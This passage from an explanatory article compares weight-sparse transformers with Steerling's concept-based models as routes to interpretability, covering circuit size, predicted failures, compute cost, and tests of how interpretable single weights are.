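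The networks were small and learned from Python code. To test how readable they were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse networks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense ones. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact network badly damaged performance on its task, which confirms that the network uses it.

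One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, one signal marks the position of any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the quoted text, which raises the logit of the matching mark. The whole circuit has nine connections.

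Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list and 0.1 for a simple one, so the network closes the right number of brackets. But if the inner list is still open after 20 tokens, the average for the nested list falls to 0.1 and the network closes only one bracket.

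Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full network. Dense networks of similar ability failed in the same way. Researchers can therefore use a readable computation to predict failures on out-of-distribution cases.

The team still needed about a researcher-day to read the circuits for each of the three tasks it studied in detail. In the circuits for the more complex tasks, some parts also served other purposes. Unlike Steerling's known concepts, the parts have no names until a person works out what they do. But the circuits are made of the network's own connections, which most post-hoc explanations don't describe directly.

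### What happens as sparse networks grow

Making a network of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss. Larger networks therefore offer better trade-offs between ability and readability, although the team could not keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

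More training data did not help in the same way, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. In Guide Labs' models, however, more data improved the match between names and words. A concept label provides a fixed meaning as a training target. Sparsity only limits the number of connections, so a network with more to learn may reuse them for several purposes.

Neither result accounts for compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If that multiple held at larger sizes, a sparse network would need between 6 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of training to match Chinchilla, which used about 6 × 10²³. Nobody has measured whether the multiple stays constant as models grow, but even if it does, sparse networks could not compete with leading models.

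Sparse models are inefficient partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, processing the whole matrix takes about a thousand multiplications for each useful one. Skipping the zeros means giving up the processor's specialised circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

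The training method is also inefficient. It starts with a dense network, calculates updates even for weights that will return to zero, and leaves many neurons unused. Better methods could reduce this waste. But the team argues that even purpose-built chips could not make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones, because the chips would need extra space to route each weight separately.

### Later tests and cheaper variants

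Finding small circuits for 20 chosen tasks doesn't show that the rest of a sparse network is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counts as good if this recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%.

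A rule counted only if it held up reliably on text that the language model had not seen.

| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network (simple stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network (simple stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense network | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison, because those networks share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule about sixfold. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every network had none. Some of those weights barely affect the output, but even among the influential weights in the sparse networks, only about a quarter had a reliable rule. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

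According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's sparse network joins a sparse core to a dense output step and loses less ability than a fully sparse network. Researchers can still trace much of the computation before the output step, but not the output step itself.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse networks to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with learned translators, called bridges, connecting the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example worked less well, and both involved networks of only four layers. The dense network keeps its speed, but the explanation is again post-hoc and depends on how faithful the bridges are.

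### One readable step or a readable computation

The two designs differ so much in efficiency because they make different amounts of the model readable. Steerling's concept module acts once per token, after all 32 layers have finished. It uses dense matrices, which suit ordinary hardware, and it doesn't limit superposition in the layers before it. A sparse network restricts almost every multiplication from the first layer to the last, and it loses much of the superposition that dense networks rely on.

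Users can learn different things from these models. Steerling's logits can show that the football concept made "goal" more likely, but not how the network detected that the passage was about football. With the circuit for quotation marks, users can follow the computation all the way from the opening mark to the answer.

Even Steerling's last step doesn't completely avoid superposition. Its known and unknown concepts have 134,928 directions in total, but the hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. The others must overlap, and the same hidden state can be split among the concepts in many ways. The model does compute the module's split, but a different training run could produce another one.

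Within each design, performance also falls as more of the model becomes readable. Removing Steerling's residual, which forced every prediction through concepts, lowered accuracy, and removing more weights from a sparse network raised its loss. This favours limiting readability to the parts that matter. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse network, connected by bridges to a leading model, on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusing a request.
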